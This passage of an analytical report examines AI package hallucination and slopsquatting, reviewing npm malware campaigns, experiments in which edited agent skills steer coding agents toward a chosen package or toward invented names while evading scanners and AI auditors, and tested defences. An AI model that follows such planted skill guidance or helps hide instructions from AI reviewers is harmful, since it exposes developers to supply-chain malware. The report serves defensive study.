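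Pezo identifies a real advantage of targeting models, which is that attackers can test their lure in advance. They can give the assistants that developers use a series of ordinary tasks and rewrite the README until the assistants suggest the package. They couldn't test a lure on human developers as easily or privately. The account contains no sign that the PromptMink group did this.

### Amazon's report on a different group

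On July 29, 2026, Amazon published its own findings on North Korean attacks, according to MeriTalk. They concern a different group, known as Sapphire Sleet or Stardust Chollima. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* links the group with medium confidence to malicious code in four npm packages, including axios, which has more than 100 million downloads a week.

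For three of the four, the attackers deceived a maintainer and then published a malicious update under the genuine name. An assistant that recommended axios that day would have named the right package, so the attackers did not need to influence it.

Two of the techniques in the report resemble PromptMink. Attackers split malicious code between packages that look harmless on their own, and they maintain a useful package for weeks or months before abusing users' trust in it. But the report doesn't connect these techniques to AI assistants choosing packages. It calls slopsquatting an emerging technique and doesn't name a case of it.

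The report also states that attackers now write malware "for AI reviewers to approve", but supports this only with a forecast that they will increasingly hide instructions in comments and documentation to deceive AI scanners. Such instructions would help a malicious package pass a check, though an agent would still need a reason to choose it.

### The npm wave of August 2026

In early August 2026, more than 700 malicious packages appeared on npm within 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* put the total at 788. It says the names "appear" to be either AI slopsquats or randomly generated typosquats, although its title mentions only slopsquatting. The Hacker News (2026) repeated that description. OpenSourceMalware doesn't report asking any model for package names.

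Other companies reported different counts. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* lists 789 packages, and Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* lists 846 components. Sonatype noticed that many names combined a few recurring terms with other words, but did not mention hallucination.

CloudSEK later counted 993 packages and found a better explanation for the names. At least 850 match the names of internal packages at T-Bank, a Russian bank formerly called Tinkoff. All but seven of the others are general banking terms. Some names include the paths of internal services, so the attackers probably had a real list of the bank's systems. Others resemble the names of T-Bank's public open-source projects, which an outsider could use to guess the names of the private versions.

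The malware also points to the bank. Three of the nine host names in it belonged to T-Bank's group. On Windows, macOS and some Linux machines, the downloaded program looked for the bank's internal software repository and continued only if it got an answer. If an assistant had led a developer at another company to one of these packages, the program would normally have stopped at this check. OpenSourceMalware had found the same three host names, but couldn't tell whether they were connection tests, decoys or part of the attack.

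The wave was therefore a dependency confusion attack aimed at one company. Sonatype's *Inside a 176-Package npm Campaign Built to Beat Your Internal Dependencies* explains that npm may prefer a public package to an internal one if the public one has a higher version number. Many of the August packages had version numbers in the thirties.

OpenSourceMalware itself suspected a link to an earlier campaign called Moika. SafeDep (2026) describes Moika packages that imitated another Russian bank's payment tool and a Russian cryptocurrency business. The attackers may still have used a model to extend their list of names, and a model might produce a few of those names if asked about T-Bank's software. Neither would show that the attackers were trying to reach users of AI assistants.

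Many of the packages had no install script and ran when a program loaded them, so npm's new restrictions would not have stopped them.

### The package called unused-imports

ESLint checks JavaScript code for mistakes, and the add-on `eslint-plugin-unused-imports` finds imported code that a program never uses. In 2025 somebody published a malicious package called `unused-imports` as part of a campaign that Koi Security named PhantomRaven. Koi found 126 packages with more than 86,000 downloads, and Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) added 83 more.

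The packages on npm contained only a harmless greeting. Their dependency lists included a web address in place of a package name, so npm downloaded the harmful code directly from the publisher's server. The npm website showed the packages as having no dependencies, and the publisher could change that code at any time without releasing a new version.

Koi states that the publisher chose the names to exploit AI hallucinations and that victims installed the packages on an AI's recommendation, but it publishes no model answers or conversations. It did find other people's packages that listed PhantomRaven packages as dependencies. Those developers evidently added the wrong name, but there is no evidence of who or what suggested it.

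The short name comes from ESLint's configuration files, where developers can leave out the `eslint-plugin-` prefix, so `unused-imports` is a correct entry there. It becomes a mistake only when somebody copies it into an install command. Babel, a tool that converts new JavaScript for older browsers, also allows short names, and many PhantomRaven packages had the name of a Babel add-on without its prefix. A model trained on configuration files could easily make the same mistake as a person.

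An attacker could have collected the whole list without consulting a model, by extracting names from public configuration files and checking which were unregistered. Sonatype's list supports this, since one package name is a placeholder phrase for whatever configuration the reader already uses, and others imitate companies' own tools.

Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found another 88 packages from the same publisher and thought that the publisher had chosen some of the names in the hope that developers would drop a prefix. They call this slopsquatting, but they use the word for any unclaimed name that a legitimate project could plausibly use, whether or not AI is involved.

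In March 2026 the publisher contacted Misal and Raj and denied any malicious intent. The packages collected email addresses and details of computers and build systems, supposedly to show companies that they were vulnerable and perhaps earn a reward. Misal and Raj found no sign that the packages stole passwords or keys, although Koi had said they did. They still objected that the publisher had used more than 50 disposable accounts, told nobody about the research, and collected far more data than the research required.

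Durnas reports that `unused-imports` still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. These downloads could come from AI recommendations, outdated documentation, or projects that kept reinstalling the package. Durnas considers the case a possible slopsquatting attack but accepts that the publisher's intention can't be proved.

### Steering an agent towards a chosen package

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of attribution, because researchers can run the same model with and without the manipulation. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack in which the attacker picks a package and edits an ordinary agent skill so that the agent prefers that package in later tasks. The researchers call this Dependency Steering. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, its training data or the user's requests.

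The paper measures the share of ordinary coding requests for which the chosen package appears in the answer's imports, install commands or dependency files.

The simplest version recommended the package openly in the skill. This often worked moderately well, but a reviewer could spot it. The researchers also built two automated searches for better wording. One used a statistical method to choose among fixed types of edit. In the other, a language model proposed additions and a scorer rated each on whether the agent adopted the package, whether the addition looked innocent, and whether it read naturally. In one setting, any addition that named the package was automatically given the lowest score.

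This last method raised the rate substantially on open models including Llama 3.1, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder. The effect carried over to other models and kinds of task. The scanners and AI auditors tested had difficulty detecting the edited skills. The experiments counted package names in answers but did not check whether the packages were then installed.

Liu and colleagues call the result a targeted hallucination. The term is a little misleading, since the model is following guidance that somebody gave it. For the same reason, a model that rarely invents names on its own may still be vulnerable.

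### Instructions that make a model invent more names

An attacker can also make the agent less careful without specifying a package. In *Harmless Yet Harmful*, Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested skills that encouraged models to be imaginative and thorough. They used the Python prompts from Spracklen's study and compared the results with those for an ordinary skill from a public marketplace.

The strongest skills came from an automated search that generated about 1,000 variants over 50 rounds and kept those that led to the most invented names. The researchers also made a disguised version by asking a model to rewrite a normal skill so that it stayed useful and aroused no suspicion. The table gives the share of answers with at least one invented package, for tasks based on long-established Python packages.

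| Model | Ordinary skill | Optimized skill | Disguised skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 5.2% | 12.3% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 3.5% | 57.8% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.9% | 27.3% | 10.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 37.2% | 51.4% | 38.9% |

The largest effect was on the bigger Qwen model, whose rate rose from 4.5% to 79.0% on tasks based on recently popular packages. A skill optimized on that model also raised GPT-5's rate from 1.3% to 29.3%, but it barely affected Llama 3.1 8B, which went from 16.4% to 17.7%. GPT-5 had the lowest rate with the ordinary skill, so a low starting rate does not guarantee resistance. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but nobody appears to have repeated the test on them.

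The paper's central claim is that harmless-sounding instructions can cause large increases, but in its results the large increases came from the optimized skills. The researchers acknowledge that these sometimes contained odd or pushy wording that a scanner or a person might notice. Adding a simple phrase about imagination or completeness had only a limited effect. The disguised skills were much weaker than the optimized ones in the table, though they still more than doubled the rate for the larger Qwen model.

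Part of the increase may come from answers that use more packages, because each added name is another chance for a wrong one, as in Li and Gao's prompts that required packages. The search could add guidance that favoured outside packages, and it scored a skill mainly by the number of invented names.

The disguised skill had a bigger effect on install commands. For Gemma, the rate of invented names in these commands rose from 17.4% to 63.9%. Only 10.6% of answers contained any invented name, so the two figures can't have the same denominator. The 63.9% figure probably covers only answers with an install command, and could be based on a small number of them.

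Hsu and colleagues also found that the larger Qwen model repeated invented names more often under the optimized skill, with the share of distinct names falling from 73.7% to 54.4%. They interpret this as the model's output concentrating on certain names, which would help an attacker decide what to register. But a model that generates many more invented names will produce more repeats anyway, so a fair comparison would need the same number of invented names from both conditions.

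### Compared with waiting for a model's mistake

| Method | Cost | Reach | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register a name that models already invent | Churilov's test of five models cost about $1,160, and registration is free | Anyone whose assistant repeats the name | The package, and perhaps a chat log |
| Publish a credible package, as in PromptMink | Months of upkeep, with 60 packages and more than 20 domains and IP addresses | Developers and agents that need its functions | A public history of versions and dependencies |
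| Plant a skill that favours one package | A search for effective wording, plus a package to install | Users of that skill, in many later tasks | The edited skill and the package |
| Plant a skill that encourages invention | About 14 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, then registering the names | Users of that skill, if an invented name matches a registered one | The edited skill, which need not name any package |

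Waiting takes the least work and can reach the most people, but the attacker can't control who they are. Few of Churilov's invented names had been registered after six months, which suggests that few attackers have tried it or that most have chosen other names. PromptMink took far more work, but it targeted people likely to have cryptocurrency wallets, so even a few installs could be worth the effort.

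A malicious skill must first reach users, and forks may spread it, as they did `react-codeshift`. An attacker who encourages the agent to invent package names also depends on it choosing a name they have registered. Steering the agent to one package avoids that uncertainty.

Hijacking a genuine package can reach far more people than any of these methods. AWS cites an estimate that the malicious versions of debug and chalk, two of the packages in its report, affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. A group able to deceive the maintainers of such packages has little reason to depend on an assistant choosing an unknown one. AI has made it easier for other attackers to plant a package for assistants to choose, since a model can write the bait, its documentation and the malware.

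The methods also leave different evidence for investigators. A planted skill can remain in a repository, so investigators can compare it with the original and rerun the agent with each version. PromptMink's bait packages left a public record of each dependency change. When a model invents a name unprompted, the only record of the suggestion may be in the user's chat history, and the lockfile entry is the same as if the user had typed the name from memory.

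## Checks and model changes that have been tested

Checking that a package exists is most useful before its name goes into documentation or a dependency file, where an unclaimed name could sit until an attacker registers it. The usual advice against invented package names is to look up each name before installing it, but a missing package can't be installed anyway. A program can run the check in a moment, because PyPI's server returns the code 200 if a package has that name and 404 if none does.

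An HTTP 200 result can be misleading because an attacker may have registered the name, or it may belong to a legitimate project that does something else.

### A real package that does the wrong job

A Python developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs the package `tabula-py`. Programs import it as `tabula`, so a model may suggest `pip install tabula`. When Schipper looked up that name on September 2, 2026, for *Slopsquatting* (2026), it belonged to an unrelated tool that formats tables as plain text and was last released in November 2012. The name passes the existence check, the installation succeeds and the lockfile records the package. The developer learns of the mistake only when the program calls a PDF function that the package doesn't have.

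Raj and Sahu's detector for invented package names first checks whether a package exists, then uses a classifier to judge whether an existing package looks suspicious. In 385 runs, it flagged 179 package mentions. Half of the names did not exist, and the other half were on PyPI, so an existence check alone would have passed them.

There is little sign that attackers made the existing packages, which Raj and Sahu describe as squats and lookalikes. Two names, `pil` and `faiss`, account for 46 of the 90 mentions. Both are old packages with names similar to those of the packages developers want. Another, `haystack`, searches a program's memory, while the model presumably meant `haystack-ai`, a framework for building AI applications. The result is good evidence that models confuse real packages, but it gives little indication of how often attackers have already registered the names that models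 suggest.

The classifier mostly measures whether a package looks maintained. The number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link provide 82% of its signal, and a simple rule based on those two facts worked equally well. An attacker can add a GitHub link and a second maintainer account within minutes.

Existence checks also raise false alarms. Schipper extracted every install command that his coding agents had proposed in August 2026 and found 34 different package names. Only one was missing from the registries, a tool he had written and never published. A company with many internal packages would see such alarms often, and its developers might start to ignore them.

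### When an attacker's name joins the list

Many defences treat a package name as real if it is in the registry, but anyone can add a name by publishing a package. If an attacker does this, a tool that restricts a model to registered names will allow the attacker's package once the tool's list is updated. A tool that searches the registry for suitable packages to show the model may also return the attacker's package, with a description the attacker wrote to match the task.

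Attackers can also exploit the training meant to stop a model from inventing names. Developers need examples of good and bad answers for this training. Once an attacker registers an invented name, an automatic check for whether the name exists will move it from the bad examples to the good ones, and the training will then encourage the model to recommend it. The same error can make measured rates of invented names too low.

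An older copy of the list offers some protection. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), described below, counts a package as real only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff. A name that an attacker registers after the model starts inventing it therefore still counts as invented. However, the rule also counts every genuine package first published after the cutoff as invented, and it doesn't remove malicious packages released before then.

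### Restricting the model to known names

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relies on a registry's list of package names being finite. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every possible next token. While the model is writing a package name, PackMonitor changes those scores so that the model can't produce a name outside the list.

Suppose PackMonitor's list contained only `tabula`, `tabula-py` and `tabulate`. The tool does nothing until the model writes `pip install` in a code block. If the model then writes `tabul`, PackMonitor blocks every token that can't lead to one of the three names. After `tabula`, the model can end the name, which is already complete, or continue to either of the longer ones. PackMonitor doesn't check which of the three packages the developer needs.

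The list of real package names had 706,618 entries from PyPI. Checking it from scratch for each answer would be slow, so the researchers converted it once into a structure that a program can load in less than a tenth of a second.

PackMonitor was tested on five open models from 2023 and 2024 with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, including CodeLlama and Llama 3.1. An automated tester gave each model 1,000 tasks. Without PackMonitor, between 3.3% and 8.4% of the packages that the models recommended did not exist. With it, all of them existed, because the tool only allows package names that are on its list.

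Answers took 7 to 28% longer with the tool. The paper gives the longest delay as about 0.2 seconds, but its measurements for CodeLlama show almost 0.6 seconds. Scores on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, didn't change. That is reassuring but weak evidence, because the tool is inactive without an install command and the problems seldom call for one.

The experiments did not measure whether the packages suited the task, and this matters more than the delay. When a model starts writing an invented name, PackMonitor forces it to finish with a real one, which may be unrelated to the task. The wrong package then installs normally, whereas an invented name would have failed to install and the developer would have noticed. The tool could therefore make some mistakes harder to see, which would help an attacker whose package is on the list.

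PackMonitor would be safer with a short list of company-approved packages, which the researchers mention but didn't test. They also didn't test it with dependency files, CI configuration or coding agents. Only somebody who runs the model can change its token scores, so customers of a commercial assistant would have to wait for its maker to add the feature.

### Editing the model

Retraining can make a model less likely to invent package names, without the need for a separate checking tool. In the first large study, Spracklen's team retrained two open models on answers that contained no invented packages. The share of invented names fell from 16.1% to 2.7% for DeepSeek Coder and from 26.3% to 10.3% for CodeLlama. But both models became much worse at writing code. On the HumanEval coding benchmark, DeepSeek Coder's score dropped from 72.6% to 45.7%, and CodeLlama's from 18.3% to 4.3%.

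BOUND, a method from Liu, Zhao and colleagues, changes much less of the model. They took 50 requests for which a model invented a package in more than half of its answers, and listed the real and invented names it had given. Next they calculated which parts of the model most affected its preference for the invented names. They added small sets of new parameters to the five most influential parts and trained only these parameters.

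The training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, and it penalizes changes in how the model answers other questions. Finding the right parts of the model and training them took under two minutes on average on a server with powerful graphics processors, and the new parameters take up less than a megabyte.

The researchers tested BOUND on DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, using requests that were not used in training but also tended to produce invented names.

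| Task | Invented names before | Invented names after |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending packages | 44.2% | 15.3% |
| Writing install commands | 33.4% | 22.0% |
| Writing complete programs | 26.2% | 22.8% |

The gain was largest on the task used for training and smallest on writing programs, which is what most people use these models for. HumanEval scores changed by less than two percentage points on the main measure. The share of recommendations with at least one real package rose slightly on average but fell from 80% to 74% for Qwen3. The researchers checked only that a package existed, so a real package may not have been the right one.

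Developers would have to repeat the editing for every new model. Each edit takes minutes, but only a company that controls its model can make it.

### Making a model unlearn invented names

In unlearning, developers collect the names that a model invents and train it to make those names less likely. The model may then invent other names, so an adaptive method prompts the model again after training and adds any new invented names to the next round.

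The main risk of suppressing invented names is that the model stops recommending packages altogether. BOUND tested a version of its method without the training on real names, keeping the suppression and the penalty for other changes. Invented names fell to between 0 and 9% of those the models gave, but only 15% of answers still contained a real package, compared with 82% under the full method. Qwen3 named no real packages.

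This was a single round of training, not a test of adaptive unlearning, which could do better if it also rewards real names. Any report of a low hallucination rate after unlearning should therefore also state how many useful packages the model still suggests. The method also depends on a correct list of invented names, so it needs the same protection against names that attackers have since registered.

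### Asking the model to confirm each name

Chain-of-Confirmation, which Li and Gao tested on GPT-4o-mini, needs no access to the model's internals. The model first answers a coding question as usual. It then lists the packages in its answer in response to a second prompt, and replies only yes or no to further prompts about whether each one exists. Finally, it rewrites the code using only the packages it has confirmed.

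The method is based on the idea that a model may judge a name more accurately when asked about it separately than while writing a program. Li and Gao compared the method with two simpler prompts on 20,721 coding questions. In one prompt, they told the model not to recommend packages or URLs that nobody could successfully request. In the other, they told it to avoid packages and URLs.

| Method | Packages named | Invented | Share invented | Real packages left |
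|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1,925 | 146 | 7.6% | 1,779 |
| "Only names that work" prompt | 1,398 | 90 | 6.4% | 1,308 |
| "Avoid packages" prompt | 809 | 46 | 5.7% | 763 |
| Chain-of-Confirmation | 1,569 | 57 | 3.6% | 1,512 |

Chain-of-Confirmation halved the share of invented package names but also lost 15% of the real ones. The two simpler prompts lost 26% and 57% of the real names and reduced the share of invented names by less. Some of the lost packages may have been unnecessary, since programmers can often manage without an outside package, but the experiment didn't check whether the rewritten code worked.

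Checking an answer with three packages takes five extra requests to the model, while three registry lookups would show whether the names exist. One advantage of relying on the model is that an attacker can't affect the check by registering a name after the model's training, but for the same reason the check may reject a genuine new package.

### Seven defences compared

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compares seven methods that work while a model is answering, without retraining it. The researchers asked eight open models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to recommend packages for 1,000 tasks in each of Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust.

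Retrieval gives the model five packages from the registry that seem to fit the task. In self-refinement, the model criticizes and revises its own list up to five times. The other five methods change how the model picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. Nudging uses a second model when the first model's confidence is low. Contrastive decoding prefers tokens that a strong model rates much higher than a weak one does. DoLa compares early and late stages of processing within one model, and ALCD makes this comparison only at selected points.

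The team also wrote hostile prompts that each named a nonexistent package and told the model to install and use it. The agent skill with the `react-codeshift` command did much the same by accident. In the table below, the first two columns are averages over all 32 combinations of model and language, and the last column compares the number of real Python packages recommended with the number recommended without a defence. Most of these figures were calculated from the published results.

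| Defence | Invented, ordinary prompts | Invented, hostile prompts | Real Python packages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | 73.2% | 100% |
| Retrieval | 18.1% | 59.3% | 88% |
| Self-refinement | 25.6% | 59.9% | 53% |
| Greedy decoding | 25.6% | 74.7% | 64% |
| Nudging | 26.5% | 73.8% | 23% |
| Contrastive decoding | 29.8% | 74.8% | 30% |
| ALCD | 33.8% | 81.1% | 59% |
| DoLa | 38.0% | 84.9% | 58% |

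Retrieval did best overall and lost the fewest real packages, but in JavaScript it raised the share of invented names from 23% to 36% and made seven of the eight models worse. The researchers suspect that the search index or its settings caused this. In PackMonitor's tests, retrieval barely helped four of the five models. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a list of ten real skills almost stopped small models from inventing skill names. The quality of the search seems to matter more than whether one is used.

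Only retrieval and self-refinement were at all effective against hostile prompts, and more than half of the names were still invented overall. The five methods based on token choice cannot check whether a name is real, and a model is more likely to give a name that appears in the prompt. Self-refinement worked better for more capable models. It cut the rate of invented names for Llama 3.1 8B from 71% to 33% on hostile Python prompts, but did not help the smallest DeepSeek model.

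The researchers also scored usefulness by checking whether each recommended package matched the one whose description had inspired the task. Greedy decoding scored highest, followed by self-refinement and nudging. The published ranking doesn't include retrieval, which was the best method for avoiding invented names. On average, only about 13% of the recommended packages matched the intended one, although many of the others may have been reasonable alternatives.

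The result for greedy decoding may be unreliable. For DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the rates with greedy decoding on ordinary prompts match those with no defence to the last decimal in all four languages. Two different ways of choosing tokens are unlikely to agree so exactly, so some figures in the table may have been copied. None of the models tested is comparable to a leading assistant of 2026, and a method that fails on a small model could still work on a stronger one.

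### Coding agents that look things up

Agents can check a package name while they work. In *Slopsquatting*, Park tested the agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor in 2025 for the security company Trend Micro. Cursor had three extra tools, for looking up current documentation, searching the web and breaking a task into steps.

A model wrote 100 web development tasks that each required several very recent Python libraries. Eleven models answered all of them without agent tools, and most answers contained no invented package names. Park then took the ten tasks that had produced the most invented names and ran them by hand on coding agents. Claude Code and Codex invented about half as many names as the models had, and Cursor with its tools invented the fewest.

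The way the tasks were selected weakens the comparison. Some of the ten were probably chosen partly because the models had bad luck on them in the first run, so even rerunning the same models would have tended to give better results. Park gives the reduction only as roughly half, and ten tasks are too few to rank three agents.

Several tasks also asked for specific libraries that were not on PyPI. In three of Park's five printed examples, every missing package was named in the task. An agent that copies such a name hasn't invented it, though a careful agent would have reported that the library doesn't exist. These examples are closer to the hostile prompts in the comparison of seven defences than to ordinary hallucination.

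Park says Cursor's tools validate each dependency against a live index, but as he describes them, none of the three looks up packages in PyPI. In one of the examples, a web search found a JavaScript tool and led the agent to suggest its name for a Python project. The test shows that documentation and search are not a substitute for a registry lookup, but not how an agent would perform with one.

### Limits on what gets installed

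The remaining defences restrict what can happen after a model gives a wrong name. Researchers have published few tests of these defences with AI assistants, so most of the support for them comes from advice or from how past attacks unfolded.

An approved package list can prevent both failures of the existence check. The company's installer refuses any package that a reviewer hasn't accepted, so it blocks an attacker's package and the wrong `tabula`. The difficulty is the amount of reviewing. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) cites Bloom Security's finding that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and up to about 350 on a developer's. Many of those must be packages that a company already uses, but the report doesn't give the number of new ones.

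A waiting period blocks releases younger than, say, a week, so that scanners and other users can find any malware first. It would have worked against the malicious LiteLLM release, which PyPI quarantined within hours, but done little against the PromptMink campaign's packages, some of which stayed up for months. It also delays urgent security fixes, so companies need a way to make exceptions.

A lockfile with hashes can serve as an approved list for one project, provided the agent can't add to it without approval.

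Registries can also ban names that models often invent. Schipper credits PyPI's bans and its rules against near-identical spellings with blocking 68 of the 109 Python names on Churilov's earlier list, though some of the 68 were unavailable only because a package already had that name. A ban protects users of every model at once and requires nothing from them. But registries would need to keep collecting invented names from new models, and each ban also stops honest projects from using the name.

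### Limits on what an install can reach

TrendAI's *Slopsquatting*, a short version of Park's report, recommends that developers install AI-suggested packages in a disposable container, an isolated environment they delete afterwards. It also recommends that the container connect only to approved registries and that a person review unfamiliar packages. It gives no test results for these measures.

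Isolation is sound in principle because code can't steal files or keys that its environment doesn't contain. The protection ends when the developer moves the package into the product, where it runs with real data. Malware designed to activate only after that move would appear harmless in the container. A build also needs some secrets, and isolation doesn't hide those from code running inside the build.

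Companies can apply the same kind of connection limit to CI jobs by listing the domains a job may contact. This is one of the few controls that would stop an invented webhook or setup script even if an attacker had registered its domain, since nobody would have put it on the list. It's weaker against malicious code that uses a permitted service. The attack on `tj-actions/changed-files` exposed secrets in build logs, which required no connection to an unfamiliar server. An attacker can also send stolen data to a GitHub account if the job is allowed to use GitHub.

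For webhooks and other endpoints, the best source is the provider's own console, the settings page a customer sees after logging in. The service creates the address there, and the developer copies it into the build system's secret store. The assistant then writes only the name of the stored setting, so it never has to guess the address. Nobody appears to have measured how well this works in practice. The developer should open the console from a bookmark, because an assistant may also give the wrong login page.

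### Proof of origin also depends on names

Developers might try to avoid these problems by checking where a package came from, and npm offers a feature called Trusted Publishing for this purpose. As Datadog Security Labs explains, a package's maintainers register the repository and workflow that may publish it. When that workflow runs, npm verifies its identity and issues it a short-lived publishing credential. An attacker who steals a maintainer's old password or token can't use it to publish if the maintainers have disabled publishing by those methods.

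In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in this arrangement. Adebayo reports that npm had identified trusted repositories by name rather than by the permanent ID that GitHub gives each one. According to Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, anyone could claim a repository name that a project had abandoned and publish to that project's npm package. An attacker didn't need a stolen password, because npm accepted the release based on the repository's name.

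More than 1,500 packages, with over 10 million combined downloads, were vulnerable. GitHub released a fix on October 2, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem. A publisher setting that nobody has validated now expires after 48 hours, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

Bloom also says it stopped a customer's AI agent from installing one of the affected packages. That shows agents do use such packages, but "affected" means that an attacker could have taken over the package, not that it contained malware.

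The same flaw affects renamed GitHub accounts, but here the outdated name was in the registry's own security settings. Even if an assistant had recommended the right package and a developer had confirmed that it came from the registered repository, a stranger could still have written the code.

Fixing the names still leaves the proof incomplete, because attackers can also take over the genuine workflow. On June 1, 2026, attackers used a compromised maintainer account to publish more than 30 malicious packages under Red Hat's npm scope. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that npm's publishing checks accepted the packages and that they had valid provenance, the signed record of where and how a package was built. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another compromised package, from September 2026, that also had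 valid provenance.

SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for provenance, describes a May attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, that did not require a maintainer's account. The attacker opened a pull request, and a badly configured workflow ran its code with TanStack's own permissions. That code left altered files in a shared cache. When the real release workflow later loaded those files, code in them took the workflow's publishing token from memory and used it to publish to npm.

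Provenance is still useful because it ties a release to a repository that investigators can examine, but it doesn't show whether that repository is the right one. Someone who registers an invented package name can publish from their own repository and get a valid provenance record.

### Why addresses are harder to check than package names

PackMonitor depends on PyPI's published list of all its package names. No such list exists for web addresses. Records of registered domains leave out subdomains and paths, and they don't show which domain a company uses for its API.

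A public list of correct webhook addresses would be impossible even in principle. The correct address often belongs to one customer, so two customers who ask an assistant the same question need different answers. The address often also contains a secret, so publishing it would let strangers send messages to it.

Li and Gao propose a browser add-on that would look up every URL, repository and build step in a model's answer and warn the developer about problems. They used the same lookups to measure errors but didn't test the add-on with developers. It would catch dead links and unclaimed account names, but it could miss an attacker's server, which answers normally and can return the same success code as the real server when it receives a webhook message.

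A company can still write its own list, because it uses far fewer services than exist on the internet. The table below therefore includes private lists as a separate defence. "Advice" means that the method is reasonable but no published work has tested it against wrong references from AI.

| Defence | Packages | Repositories | Domains | Webhooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence check | Finds unclaimed names | Finds missing repositories, but not risky redirects | Finds unregistered domains | Finds dead addresses |
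| Limiting the model to a public list | No unlisted names in tests | Untested | No suitable list | No list possible |
| Editing or retraining | Fewer invented names, with a smaller gain in code | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Search or retrieval | Mixed results | Far fewer wrong owners when agents searched before cloning | Fewer invented links, but attackers' pages can appear | Untested |
| Private approved list | Advice; needs regular review | Advice; must include the owner | Advice; also covers new domains that a watch list misses | Advice; copy the address from the provider's console |
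| Waiting period | Advice; stops malware that others find quickly | Untested | Advice; stops attacks from new domains | Advice; same as for domains |
| Fixed hash | Keeps the file the same, whoever wrote it | Pinning keeps the code the same, whoever wrote it | Can protect a downloaded script | No use, because the build downloads nothing |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Advice; makes theft harder after a bad install | Advice; same as for packages | Advice; blocks unlisted domains | Advice; misses a wrong account on an allowed service |
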